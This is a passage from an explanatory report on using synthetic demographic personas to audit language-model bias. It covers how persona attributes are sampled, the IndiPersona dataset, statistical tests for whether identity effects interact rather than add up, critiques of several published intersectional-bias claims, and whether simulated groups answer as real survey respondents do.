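Scores drop by an average of 9.7 percentage points from typical to unusual stances. Relative to the first column, adding a group label that fits the stance barely changes the scores, while adding one that clashes with it makes the model more likely to argue for the wrong side. The models apparently fell back on what most members of the group believe, although the prompt specified a different stance. Independent sampling makes this worse because, with two political labels and two opposing stances, half of all profiles will be incongruous.

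These models are old, and the strongest of them, GPT-3.5, had trouble only with politics. Later work suggests that at least small models still struggle. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) built personas from real survey respondents and had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predict those people's answers. With an ordinary prompt, the models averaged 27% to 29% accuracy. On politics, all three scored exactly 13.8%, which suggests they gave much the same answers whoever the persona was. A training method designed to preserve the persona's unusual views raised the averages to between 38% and 41%. These scores cover typical and atypical people alike, so incongruity is only part of the difficulty.

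An unusual profile can also make a model more careful. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how often 12 newer models drew conclusions about a user that went beyond the evidence, by relying on a stereotype or making something up. The rate was 44.8% for 50 personas who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for 50 who defied them. All 12 models showed a gap, from 4.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. One possible reason is that a surprising detail discourages further guesses.

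Unlikely combinations therefore change models' behaviour in ways that depend on the task, and a designer can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

### IndiPersona, a dataset that keeps its contradictions

Some designers accept these problems on purpose. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, built IndiPersona, a set of 10,000 synthetic Indian personas, to test whether the effects of different identities interact. Each persona has six attributes:

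| Attribute | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 3 | man, woman, transgender person |
| Age | 5 | child, young adult, senior citizen |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | heterosexual, gay, lesbian, queer |
| Socioeconomic status | 6 | poor working class, middle class, ultra rich |
| Religion | 6 | Hindu, Muslim, Sikh |
| Caste and community | 31 | Brahmin, Dalit, Yadav |

Rahul and colleagues assigned every attribute except religion by quota, independently of the others, so the values of each of these attributes appear equally often. They then chose a religion from those in which the persona's caste occurs. This rules out, for example, a Brahmin Muslim, and leaves 38 of the 186 possible pairs of caste and religion.

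Each persona appears in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as a queue at a public office. The scene gives the person's gender first, then the other five attributes in random order, one sentence each. In one scene, a woman waits for a ferry. Her family is Kamma, she looks like a young adult, her household seems lower middle class, a relative calls her a lesbian, and she grew up Hindu. The model then rates how far it agrees with one of 82 statements adapted from personality and mental health questionnaires, such as "This person is the life of the party".

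The quotas are independent because attributes are correlated in real populations. In a natural sample, it would be hard to separate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts, and some combinations would be too rare to study. Rahul and colleagues write that the design "trades realism for estimability". Under these quotas, a third of the personas are transgender and a sixth are ultra rich.

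The same rule produces contradictions, such as men described as lesbian, and sensitive combinations, such as children with a stated sexual orientation. Rahul and colleagues kept both so that they could estimate every combination. Based on the quotas, about one persona in 12 is a man described as lesbian, and one in five is a child with a stated orientation. Together they make up more than a quarter of the dataset.

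Rahul and colleagues warn that the personas show how models treat combinations of labels, "not how bias falls on India's population", and that an unusual result for a contradictory combination may be a reaction to the contradiction itself. They point out that none of their three main findings concerns such a combination. This is true of the pairs of labels involved, such as "man" and "queer", but each pair is spread over all five ages, so about a fifth of the personas behind each finding are still children with a stated orientation. Repeating the analysis on adults alone would show whether they affect the findings.

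Even with 10,000 personas, some groups are small. Each caste or community has about 323 personas on average, and each combination of caste and class averages about 54. By chance, 47 of the 186 combinations have fewer than 50, which Rahul and colleagues considered too few for their main test. To study caste and class together, they instead took individual personas and wrote four versions of each, changing the caste, the class, both or neither.

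The caste list includes both "Dalit" and "SC", the official abbreviation for Scheduled Castes, although the two terms mostly describe the same people. No sampling rule can fix this overlap. Rahul and colleagues call the list a simplified working representation.

### What each remedy can estimate

Designers who want more realistic profiles have several options, which need different data and answer different questions.

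| Remedy | What it needs | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude impossible pairs | A list of pairs to exclude | Average effect over the remaining profiles, equally weighted | The remaining weights are still unrealistic |
| Draw whole profiles from records | Census or survey data with all the attributes together | Average effect in the population | Few profiles from small groups |
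| Draw each attribute from its population share | Separate totals for each attribute | Average effect in the population, if no three attributes interact | Unlikely combinations remain |
| Reweight the results | Population shares, and a sample that includes every relevant profile | Equal-weight and population averages from the same data | Less precise |
| Use a tag-based generator | Probabilities chosen by the designer | Averages for the population those probabilities describe | The generated wording can differ between groups |

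The most common repair is to exclude impossible pairs, but de la Cuesta and colleagues show why this isn't enough. Removing doctors without degrees leaves in place the two-thirds of Republican candidate profiles that are not pro-life, because such candidates do exist. Exclusion also makes attributes correlated. If every doctor has a degree, comparing all profiles with degrees to all those without partly compares doctors with people in other jobs. The effect of a degree therefore has to be estimated from profiles with jobs that people can hold with or without one.

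Designers also have to distinguish impossible combinations of attributes from unusual ones. *MatrAIx* (2026), which describes a very large collection of personas, gives impossible values a probability of zero. For example, a persona whose main language is English cannot have "none" as its level of English. Unlikely values get a low probability, which keeps rare people in the sample without giving them the same weight as common ones.

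Drawing from census or survey records gives realistic weights, but the data rarely cover every attribute together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, point out that census tables mostly give separate totals for each attribute. They found joint data on age, sex, race and state, and drew 1,000 personas per state from it. They then had a language model fill in income, education, occupation and politics, which reintroduces the model's assumptions about each group.

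A common compromise is to match each attribute's overall distribution to a real population but still draw the attributes independently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this for simulated Twitter users in the United States. Its age weights sensibly reflect Twitter's users rather than the national population, which cuts one age group's share from about 23% to 14%. But it draws race from national proportions, independently of city. A persona in El Paso, where about four in five residents are Hispanic, therefore has the same 59% chance of being non-Hispanic White as a persona anywhere else.

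Whether this matters depends on how the attributes interact. Suppose the effect of race on a model's output depends on whether the person is poor ($w = 1$) and whether they are old ($a = 1$):

$$\tau(w, a) = \beta + \gamma_w w + \gamma_a a + \zeta wa.$$

The average over a population is then

$$\beta + \gamma_w P(\text{poor}) + \gamma_a P(\text{old}) + \zeta P(\text{poor and old}).$$

Only the last term needs the joint distribution. If $\zeta$ is zero, separate totals for wealth and age are enough, however strongly the two are correlated. In the population from the start of this report, half of people are poor and half are old, but only 10% are both. Independent draws raise that share to 25%. If being both poor and old adds 8 points to the race effect, the last term should contribute 0.8 points, but with independent draws it contributes 2. In the election study, de la Cuesta and colleagues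 checked interactions between gender, party and each of four policy positions, and found that including them hardly changed the estimates, but this would need to be checked separately for a language model.

Accurate totals for single attributes can also hide errors in how those attributes combine. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million synthetic Koreans published by the chip company NVIDIA. Its totals for single attributes match official statistics, but three of its joint distributions do not, including the relation between graduates' degree subjects and their occupations. NVIDIA says in its documentation that it treated some attributes as independent, partly because public data were limited. Bae tested only combinations listed in that documentation, so the audit provides little evidence about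 the rest. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), a later study of the same dataset, adds that how well the data match official statistics depends on which population and date are used for comparison.

**Reweighting afterwards** lets a designer keep the balanced sample. Each profile gets a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the earlier example, a poor profile gets 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 and a rich one gets 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7. The same data give the 6-point average without weights and the 3.2-point average with them.

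The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted profiles can dominate the result. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of profile $i$. With these weights, 1,000 profiles are worth about 671 unweighted ones. With ten independent attributes as skewed as this one, they would be worth about 19. This is a serious loss in a survey of people, but less so for a language model, which can answer another 100,000 prompts cheaply. No weighting can recover a profile that the designer never sampled, however. The humour benchmark's complex profiles are either wholly privileged or wholly marginalised, so they contain nothing to reweight for people in between.

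Tag-based generators are useful when a test needs a full description or a CV instead of a list of labels. In *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025), the user sets the probability of each attribute value, and the software draws a set of tags, such as "female" and "research assistant", before a language model writes any text. This prevents the kind of skew that Amidei and colleagues found, and the researcher always knows which attributes a persona is supposed to have. The resulting population is realistic only if the chosen probabilities are.

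Two later steps can bring the model's assumptions back. A language model checks the tags and discards any persona whose tags look contradictory or "highly improbable" together. If the model rates female mechanics as less plausible than male ones, this filter will remove more of the women. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues do not report how many personas it removed or which ones. Another model then turns the tags into prose. In 1,000 finished personas, "resilient" appeared 110 times in descriptions of women and 45 times in descriptions of men, and "dynamic" appeared 297 and 151 times. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues call the differences marginal, since each word is a small share of all the adjectives. But a benchmark that compared these descriptions would vary the adjectives as well as gender.

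For a benchmark mainly about one attribute, *mixed randomisation*, as de la Cuesta and colleagues call it, is often a better choice. The designer gives the values of that attribute equal shares and draws all the other attributes together from population data. This estimates the population average without assuming anything about interactions. It is also the most precise of their designs for a single attribute, provided that neither profile in a pair affects how respondents judge the other. This is not a concern when a prompt describes only one person. In practice, a designer could take real survey records, remove anything that identifies the respondents, and run each record once with each race. Swapping an attribute can still create an unlikely person. For example, changing the religion in a Brahmin Hindu's record to Islam produces the combination that Rahul and colleagues took care to avoid.

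## Do the effects of several identities add up?

Drawing attributes independently lets researchers separate the effect of each identity from the effect of combining them. The idea that combinations have their own effects goes back to Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). Rahul and colleagues quote its claim that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and test whether the effect of combined identities on language models' responses differs from the sum of their separate effects.

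Crenshaw's argument was largely about law. In one of the cases she discusses, five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired White women before then, and it refused to let the plaintiffs bring a claim that combined race and sex. Because the court considered each category separately, it could not recognise a harm specific to Black women.

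Statisticians would call some of this an interaction. If a company hires White men, Black men and White women but turns away Black women, neither being Black nor being female is enough for rejection, but the combination is. Crenshaw also describes double discrimination, where a Black woman is harmed by one practice that disadvantages Black people and another that disadvantages women. These harms add up, and a court that examines one category at a time will still underestimate them. Other harms, such as a stereotype specific to Black women, differ in kind from what Black men or White women face, and a single score may miss them. A test for interactions therefore covers only part of Crenshaw's account. Rahul and colleagues accept this and call their criterion "a working definition rather than the theory's own".

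### Why the usual test fails

Suppose a model reads descriptions of people and estimates how anxious and depressed each one is. It gives a Hindu woman 3 more points of anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 more points of depression than a Hindu man. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman gets 3 more points of anxiety and 4 more points of depression than the Hindu man. The two shifts are at right angles, so the distance between her scores and his is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points.

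Many audits call a combination intersectional if it lies farther from the reference point than either identity does alone. The Muslim woman meets this criterion because she is 5 points away, while the single identities are 3 and 4 points away, even though their effects don't interact. If both identities had raised anxiety, she would be 7 points away and would meet the criterion by a wider margin.

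Write $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the shifts that two identities cause separately, with $u_a$ at least as long as $u_b$. When the effects add, the combination shifts by $u_a + u_b$, and

$$\|u_a + u_b\|^2 - \|u_a\|^2 = \|u_b\|^2 + 2\langle u_a, u_b\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the two shifts point in strongly opposed directions. If the shifts are equally long, it is positive whenever the angle between them is below 120°. The criterion therefore mostly detects whether two biases point in roughly compatible directions.

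The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose that, compared with the reference, a Hindu man, "woman" raises anxiety by 3 points and "Muslim" lowers it by 3. If the effects added up, a Muslim woman would match the reference. If she instead scores 2 points above it, the interaction is 2 points, but the criterion misses it because she is closer to the reference than either a Hindu woman or a Muslim man.

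A significance test doesn't necessarily show whether identities interact. One common test shuffles the identity labels among the profiles many times and checks how often the shuffled data produce a result as large as the real one. But shuffling removes every effect of identity, including the separate effects of sex and religion. If identity matters at all, the real data will usually produce a larger result than the shuffled data, so a significant result could come from an interaction or from two biases added together.

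To measure how often this goes wrong, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets from models' real answers about the personas in IndiPersona, keeping the average effect of each identity but removing all interactions. They then tested 738 subgroups, each defined by a pair of values such as "woman" and "Muslim". The usual criterion, tested against shuffled labels, flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset. All of these were false positives, and every dataset had at least one.

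### Measuring the distance from the sum

Their alternative, the Additive Intersectional Screen, compares each subgroup with what addition predicts. Rahul and colleagues used the models' answers to the individual questionnaire items, and also condensed them into nine scales, including extraversion, anxiety and depression. They fit a regression that gives each value of each attribute its own effect on these scores and has no interaction terms:

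$$\hat{y}_i = c + \sum_{k=1}^{6} b_{k,\,v_k(i)}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted set of scores for persona $i$, $c$ is a constant, $v_k(i)$ is the persona's value for attribute $k$ (such as "woman" for gender), and $b$ is the effect of that value. The equation includes all six attributes even when the test concerns only two. Otherwise, if the Muslim women in the sample happened to be poorer than usual, the effect of poverty would show up as an interaction.

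The next step is to average the prediction errors within a subgroup and take the length of the result. This is the *additive residual distance*,

$$\delta(a,b) = \left\| \frac{1}{n_{ab}} \sum_{i \in a,b} (y_i - \hat{y}_i) \right\|,$$

where $y_i$ is the actual set of scores and $n_{ab}$ is the number of personas with both values. In the example, a Muslim woman with 3 extra points of anxiety and 4 of depression has a distance of zero. If the model put her 1.5 points from that position, in any direction, the distance would be 1.5.

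Some distance will appear by chance, so the screen needs an estimate of how much to expect when identities matter but don't interact. To get one, Rahul and colleagues keep each persona's predicted scores, randomly flip the sign of the prediction error and add it back. A real interaction pushes the errors of a whole subgroup in the same direction, so random flips cancel it out. The separate effects of gender, caste and the other attributes stay in place, whereas shuffling the labels would remove them too. They repeat this 2,000 times, refitting the regression each time.

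At the usual 5% threshold, 738 tests would give about 37 false alarms, so the screen also has to allow for the number of tests. Small subgroups have noisier averages too, so it first expresses each distance relative to what chance produces in a subgroup of that kind. It then records the largest value across all 738 subgroups in each artificial dataset. The screen flags a subgroup in the real data only if its value exceeds 95% of those maxima. This is meant to keep the chance of any false flag in the whole search at 5%.

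To test whether the screen could find real interactions, Rahul and colleagues added some by shifting the scores of every persona in chosen subgroups. The table shows the effect of the measure separately from the effect of the chance comparison.

| Measure | Chance comparison | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther than either identity | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
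| Farther than either identity | Separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Distance from the sum | Separate effects kept | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Most of the false alarms come from shuffling the labels. With a better baseline for chance, the usual criterion produces slightly fewer false alarms than the new screen, but it finds only 32% of the planted interactions, while the new screen finds 84%.

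The 84% somewhat overstates how well the screen works, because the planted interactions copied a pattern that the screen itself had found in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. In a more informative experiment, they planted one interaction at a time and varied its direction. When the interaction moved a subgroup farther in the direction that adding the identities' effects already predicted, the screen and the usual criterion did about equally well. When an interaction of 0.8 standard deviations moved the subgroup at a right angle to that direction, the screen detected it 97% of the time and the usual criterion 35%. In a right-angle interaction, the combination of identities changes something that neither identity changes alone, which is close to Crenshaw's idea of a harm specific to Black women.

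A simpler method also did well in these tests. It fits an ordinary regression with an interaction term to each score, and corrects for uneven noise and the number of tests. It found 76% of the same planted interactions, with a similar rate of false alarms. Auditors who have continuous scores can therefore use standard software to avoid most of the problem.

### What the models' answers contained

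Rahul and colleagues then ran the screen on the real answers of 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. Using the nine scales, it flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups (3.0%). The usual criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%), and only about nine subgroups were on both lists. Most of the 52 probably reflect two ordinary biases added together. The new screen flagged 11 subgroups for a fourteenth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

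Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest pairing in every model on these scales. Its 12 subgroups made up less than 2% of those tested but accounted for a third of the flags. "Transgender person" interacted with both "queer" and "heterosexual" in all 13 open models, and "man" interacted with "queer" in 12.

These three findings are related, because a strong interaction in one subgroup distorts the predictions for other subgroups that share a label with it. When Rahul and colleagues accounted for the interaction between "transgender person" and "queer", the one between "man" and "queer" remained significant in only four of the 12 models.

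The effects were also small on any one questionnaire. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model scored a queer transgender persona 0.28 points lower than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. Overlap between the labels may partly explain this. Many people use "queer" as an umbrella term that includes transgender people, so the word adds less information about a persona already described as transgender. This would be a failure of separability, since the meaning of one label depends on the other. It would produce an interaction even without any special attitude towards queer transgender people.

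Initially, no subgroup involving caste was significant in more than four of the 13 open models. Because the subgroups that combine caste and class were small, Rahul and colleagues also ran their targeted test with four versions of each persona: rich Brahmin, rich Dalit, poor working-class Brahmin and poor working-class Dalit. The interaction between caste and class is how much the effect of changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" differs between poor and rich personas.

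For comparison, they made a similar set of swaps, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class, which they expected to interact very little. The interaction between caste and class was clearly larger than in this comparison in 12 of the 13 models. Its median size was 2.10, against 0.47 in the comparison and 2.36 in a similar test of gender identity and orientation. Models typically described poor Dalits as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than would be expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels, while the effects on anxiety and depression varied from model to model.

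An auditor who ran only the broad screen would have concluded that caste labels hardly interact with anything. The targeted test was more sensitive because each persona served as its own control.

### Rounding, scale and wording

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can produce an interaction in the answers even when the identities' effects on the model's underlying score simply add up. Suppose the underlying score for a persona is 2.2, which rounds to 2, and two identities each add 0.2. Either one alone raises the score to 2.4, so the answer is still 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, and the answer becomes 3.

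When Rahul and colleagues rounded their synthetic answers in this way, the screen gave at least one false flag in 20% of the datasets, four times the target. This figure doesn't count flags as false in subgroups where rounding alone had created an interaction large enough to detect. Counting every flag as false, which the researchers say a literal reading of their preregistered plan requires, raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives had higher rates, from 73% to 100%. Rounding created detectable interactions in only about three of the 738 subgroups in an average dataset, so it probably doesn't explain most of the flags on real answers, but it is a good reason to distrust any single flag.

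The result also depends on whether the screen uses the nine scales or the individual questions. It flagged 3.0% of subgroups with the scales and 7.5% with the questions. Neither figure is the definitive share of identities that interact. Averaging questions into a scale can hide an interaction that affects only a few of them.

Changing the wording of the prompts weakened the findings more. Rahul and colleagues reworded every prompt in two ways and reran 12 of the models. Gender identity and orientation still interacted in most models, but the direction of the interaction was unstable. With the original wording, seven of the 12 models gave queer transgender personas significantly less anxiety than adding the two separate effects would predict. Five models did so with one of the new wordings, and one model did with the other. The evidence that these labels interact is therefore much stronger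 than the evidence about whether combining them makes a model's description more or less favourable.

Only about half of the flagged subgroups were significant again in a fresh sample. That sample had 5,000 personas instead of 10,000, so some real but weak interactions would have lost significance for lack of data. The three main interactions reappeared in all five models that Rahul and colleagues retested, with one exception across the nine scales.

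### Does wealth override gender?

The same reasoning applies to published claims about language models. In a small supplementary analysis for the humour benchmark, Kim and colleagues gave speakers and listeners two attributes each and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge the intent behind 100 jokes that target no social group. Both models judged the intent more harshly when wealthy women joked to poor men than when poor men joked to wealthy women. Since the models had generally judged female speakers more favourably, Kim and colleagues concluded that wealth can override gender, and that this result reveals "non-additive intersectional effects".

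But addition predicts the same result whenever the effect of wealth is larger than the effect of sex. Suppose wealth makes a speaker seem more malicious by $w$, relative to the reverse direction, and being male does so by $g$. A wealthy man facing a poor woman then has a gap of $w + g$, while a wealthy woman facing a poor man has one of $w - g$. The second gap is positive if $w$ is larger than $g$, even without an interaction.

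For Claude, values of about 0.45 for wealth and 0.1 for sex best fit the six published gaps. The prediction column uses only those two numbers.

| Speaker → listener | Published gap | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy man → poor woman | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Wealthy woman → poor woman | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wealthy man → poor man | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Wealthy woman → poor man | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Poor man → poor woman | 0.06 | 0.11 |
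| Wealthy man → wealthy woman | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The 0.31 gap that Kim and colleagues single out is slightly smaller than the additive prediction. GPT-4o's gap for the same pair is 0.24, which matches its additive prediction.

A better test of interaction is whether wealth matters more for one sex than the other. Claude's gap between wealthy and poor people is 0.39 among men and 0.45 among women. Judging from the published p-values, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be noise. The largest departure from addition is the gap of 0.64 between wealthy men and poor women. This might mean that differing on two attributes at once matters more than the sum of the two separate differences, but Kim and colleagues don't test that possibility.

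Their claim about race and sex does use the right comparison. Claude judged White speakers more malicious than Black speakers by 18.0 percentage points among men and 11.3 among women. The 6.7-point difference between these gaps is an interaction, and they conclude from it that male identity amplifies racial bias, but they report no confidence interval or significance test for the difference.

A rough calculation suggests that the uncertainty is large. Each of the four kinds of speaker tells 100 jokes to three kinds of listener, which gives 300 judgements for each kind of speaker. If these were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, and a 95% interval would run from about −4 to 18. The real interval could be narrower because every speaker tells the same jokes, and resampling the jokes would show by how much. As published, the result is a reasonable basis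 for a larger experiment but weak evidence that Claude treats race differently for men and women.

### Simpler explanations for disadvantaged students

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that makes a stronger claim about compounding. The researchers asked four models to explain science and mathematics problems to students with different backgrounds. The Indian profiles combined eight attributes, including caste, income, disability, type of college and whether the student had been taught in English, and the American profiles combined seven. For each country, the researchers sampled 100 profiles from about 5,000 possible combinations and scored the explanations with readability formulas that estimate a school grade level.

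All four models gave low-income students simpler explanations than high-income students, although the prompts contained no information about ability. Across all the attributes, the gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues say that the effects "compound non-additively", because the combined gap is larger than any single attribute predicts.

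This is the same mistake as in the example of the Muslim woman 5 points from the reference. Five separate penalties of half a grade level would add up to a gap of 2.5 grade levels without any interaction. To show that the effects compound, Gupta and colleagues would need to compare the 2.55 gap with the sum of the separate effects, and they don't report that comparison.

They also observe that the variance in explanations rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added gender, income and caste to the profiles. Additive effects would also produce this increase, because each new attribute that affects the output adds another source of variation.

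One of their results might reflect a real interaction. High-income students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which are elite engineering colleges, received explanations 1.15 grade levels more complex than low-income students at state government colleges. In GPT-4o mini's explanations of Indian entrance exam problems, the separate gap for income was 0.43, and the reported effect size for college implies a gap of about 0.35. Together these account for roughly 0.8 of the 1.15 grade levels, leaving about 0.35 unexplained.

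But 100 profiles spread over four types of college and three income levels leave only about eight per combination. If the eight low-income students at state colleges happened to include more disabled students, their explanations would be simpler for that reason. Collecting many explanations for each profile doesn't fix this imbalance. Fitting all the attributes together, as Rahul and colleagues do, would help separate these possibilities.

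Gupta and colleagues also report how much simpler explanations became for disabled students within each caste category. This is a direct way to look for an interaction:

| Official category | Disability penalty, in grade levels |
|---|---|
| General | 0.74 |
| Other Backward Classes | 0.68 |
| Scheduled Castes | 0.54 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 1.06 |

They emphasise the disability penalty for Scheduled Tribes, India's officially recognised indigenous groups, which is 0.32 higher than the penalty for the General category. But the penalty for the other two disadvantaged groups is smaller than for the General category, and the average over all three is 0.76, almost identical to the General category's 0.74. These figures don't support a general rule that caste disadvantage makes the disability penalty worse. Something specific may happen with disabled students from Scheduled Tribes, but showing this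 would require a test of the difference between categories. The reported test only shows that the penalty within Scheduled Tribes is not zero.

### When two swaps change a decision

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions in individual decisions. The software replaces words in an existing text that are associated with one identity, then another, then both, and checks whether a model's classification changes. A bias is called hidden if the classification changes only when both sets of words are replaced. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the texts with two replacements changed the classification, and 16.62% of those changes were hidden.

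In one example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative. The classification stayed negative when the software changed only "British" to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women", but became positive when the software made both changes.

This could happen without any interaction in the model's underlying assessment. Suppose the model scores the review at −0.3 and calls anything above zero positive. If each replacement adds 0.2, one alone raises the score to −0.1, which is still not positive, but both together raise it to +0.1. The rule therefore tends to select texts whose scores were already close to a threshold, which is the same rounding problem as before.

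Rahul and colleagues applied this rule to their own sets of four personas. It flagged every pair of identities they tested in every model, including the pair chosen because its two identities should hardly interact. It also flagged nearly every questionnaire item in simulated data where the effects were purely additive. Its results agreed with their measure of interaction barely more often than expected by chance.

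The replacements can also change the sense of a text. The review says that British cinemagoers will recognise someone from Cannon and Ball, a British comedy duo. The same remark about Pakistani cinemagoers would be strange. The software checks that each new sentence has a similar grammatical structure to the original, but this doesn't detect such changes in sense. Replacing two words unrelated to identity would show how many classifications flip just because the text has become odd.

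These objections concern the explanation more than the practical finding. If a model rejects a loan application only when the applicant is both Pakistani and transgender, that person has lost the loan, however the scores combine. Souani and colleagues are right that a developer who changes one identity at a time will miss such cases. Their method is useful for finding inputs on which a model changes its decision, but the 16.62% figure doesn't measure how often identities interact.

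### Why the subgroups become so small

Testing combinations is difficult partly because their number grows much faster than the number of attributes. IndiPersona's six attributes have 55 values in total, which form 971 pairs. Three gender identities, five ages, four orientations, six classes and 38 permitted pairs of caste and religion give 13,680 complete profiles, more than the number of personas in the dataset.

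Each new attribute also divides the sample further. Splitting 1,000 profiles evenly by one two-valued attribute leaves 500 in each group, while splitting them by five such attributes leaves about 31 in each combination. Small groups make it hard to verify statistically whether a system is fair, as Rahul and colleagues note, citing *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich and colleagues, 2025).

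Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting separate effects, even with only two attributes. With equal numbers of profiles in all four combinations, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of one attribute's average effect. An interaction half as large as that effect therefore needs 16 times as many profiles to be detected as reliably. Many studies that can detect a bias against women and a bias against Black people will be much too small to tell whether the two interact.

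A negative result can therefore be weak evidence that identities don't interact. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of one standard deviation in five random subgroups, their screen found 95% of them on the nine scales. It found 52% when the interactions were half a standard deviation and 2% when they were a fifth.

This problem is often unavoidable with data about real people. The COMPAS dataset has only 11 Native American defendants, too few to divide by sex and age. With synthetic personas, benchmark designers can generate another thousand profiles for any combination that interests them, but testing every combination would still produce many false positives or require a very strict significance threshold. Designers who have reason to suspect that two particular identities interact will usually learn more from a large test of that pair, as happened with caste and class.

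### Additive effects can still do harm

Effects that simply add up can still be large, although additivity is sometimes taken as good news. Suppose a screening model invites 50% of White men, 43% of Black men, 44% of White women and 37% of Black women to interview. The effects of race and sex are −7 and −6 percentage points, and their sum, −13, equals the gap between Black women and White men. There is no interaction, but Black women are still the least likely to be invited, 6 points below Black men, the next lowest group.

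Checks on one attribute at a time can miss this. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. With equal numbers of applicants in all four groups, the model invites 40% of Black applicants and 47% of White applicants, a ratio of 85%. It invites 40.5% of women and 46.5% of men, a ratio of 87%. Both ratios pass, but Black women's rate is only 74% of White men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

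The usual criterion, that a combination fares worse than either identity alone, shows where separate disadvantages accumulate, which is Crenshaw's double discrimination. It is misleading only when researchers present the result as an interaction. An audit should report both the total gap and the departure from addition, because a group can fare better than addition predicts and still be at a disadvantage overall. If the model invited 39% of Black women instead of 37%, the interaction would be 2 points in their favour, but their rate would still be only 78% of White men's.

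## Do synthetic personas answer as real groups do?

Researchers use synthetic personas for two purposes, which need different evidence. One is to test how a model treats a label, and for this the persona doesn't have to resemble a real person. If a model rejects a fictitious candidate only when the profile says "Black", the result stands whether or not the rest of the profile is typical of Black applicants. The other is to predict how a group would react by having the model answer in its place. A simulated panel of Black voters is useful for this only if it answers roughly as Black voters do.

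Tasks in which the model plays a listener tend to shift from measuring how models respond to identity labels to predicting how real people would react. In the humour benchmark's third task, models accept jokes less readily when they play a marginalised listener. No human data is needed to show that models respond this way. But Kim and colleagues treat the gap as bias, and their prompt asks for a realistic reaction. If Black listeners really do enjoy White speakers' jokes less, an accurate model would show the same gap. Without reactions from real listeners, the score can't be used to distinguish a good forecast from a stereotype.

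In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) separate tasks where groups should differ from tasks where they shouldn't. Simulated survey answers should differ as much as real opinions do. They argue that self-descriptions should not be distinguishable by race or gender alone, because those are only part of how people see themselves. Reactions to jokes fall somewhere between these two cases, and the humour benchmark provides no evidence of how much they should differ between groups.

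Researchers who add identities to prompts only to get more varied answers, for example when brainstorming ways a product could cause harm, don't need demographic labels. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) found that short invented biographies, with details such as a cat named George, tended to produce the most varied answers in three of four models. In the fourth, star signs and personality types did well.

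### Does the model use both identities?

Simulated respondents are most tempting for studying small groups. One wave of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large survey panel, includes about thirty Black Republicans, while a language model can simulate a thousand at almost no cost. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared such simulations with the real answers.

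They took 15 waves of the panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions. For every group with at least 20 respondents, they calculated how the real members had answered. Members of each group shared one, two or three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. They then asked eight models to divide 1,000 hypothetical people matching each group's profile among the answer options. Including some variations on this method, the experiment produced about 21 million simulated distributions.

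Their main question is whether a model that reads "Black" and "Republican" uses both facts, and they look for the answer in the model's errors. Write $p_g$ for the real distribution of group $g$'s answers and $\hat{p}_g$ for the simulated one, so that the error is $e_g = \hat{p}_g - p_g$. If the model uses both identities, $A$ and $B$, the pair should inherit both errors. If it uses only $A$, the pair should inherit only that one:

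$$e_{AB} \approx e_A + e_B \quad \text{(both)}, \qquad e_{AB} \approx e_A \quad \text{(one)}.$$

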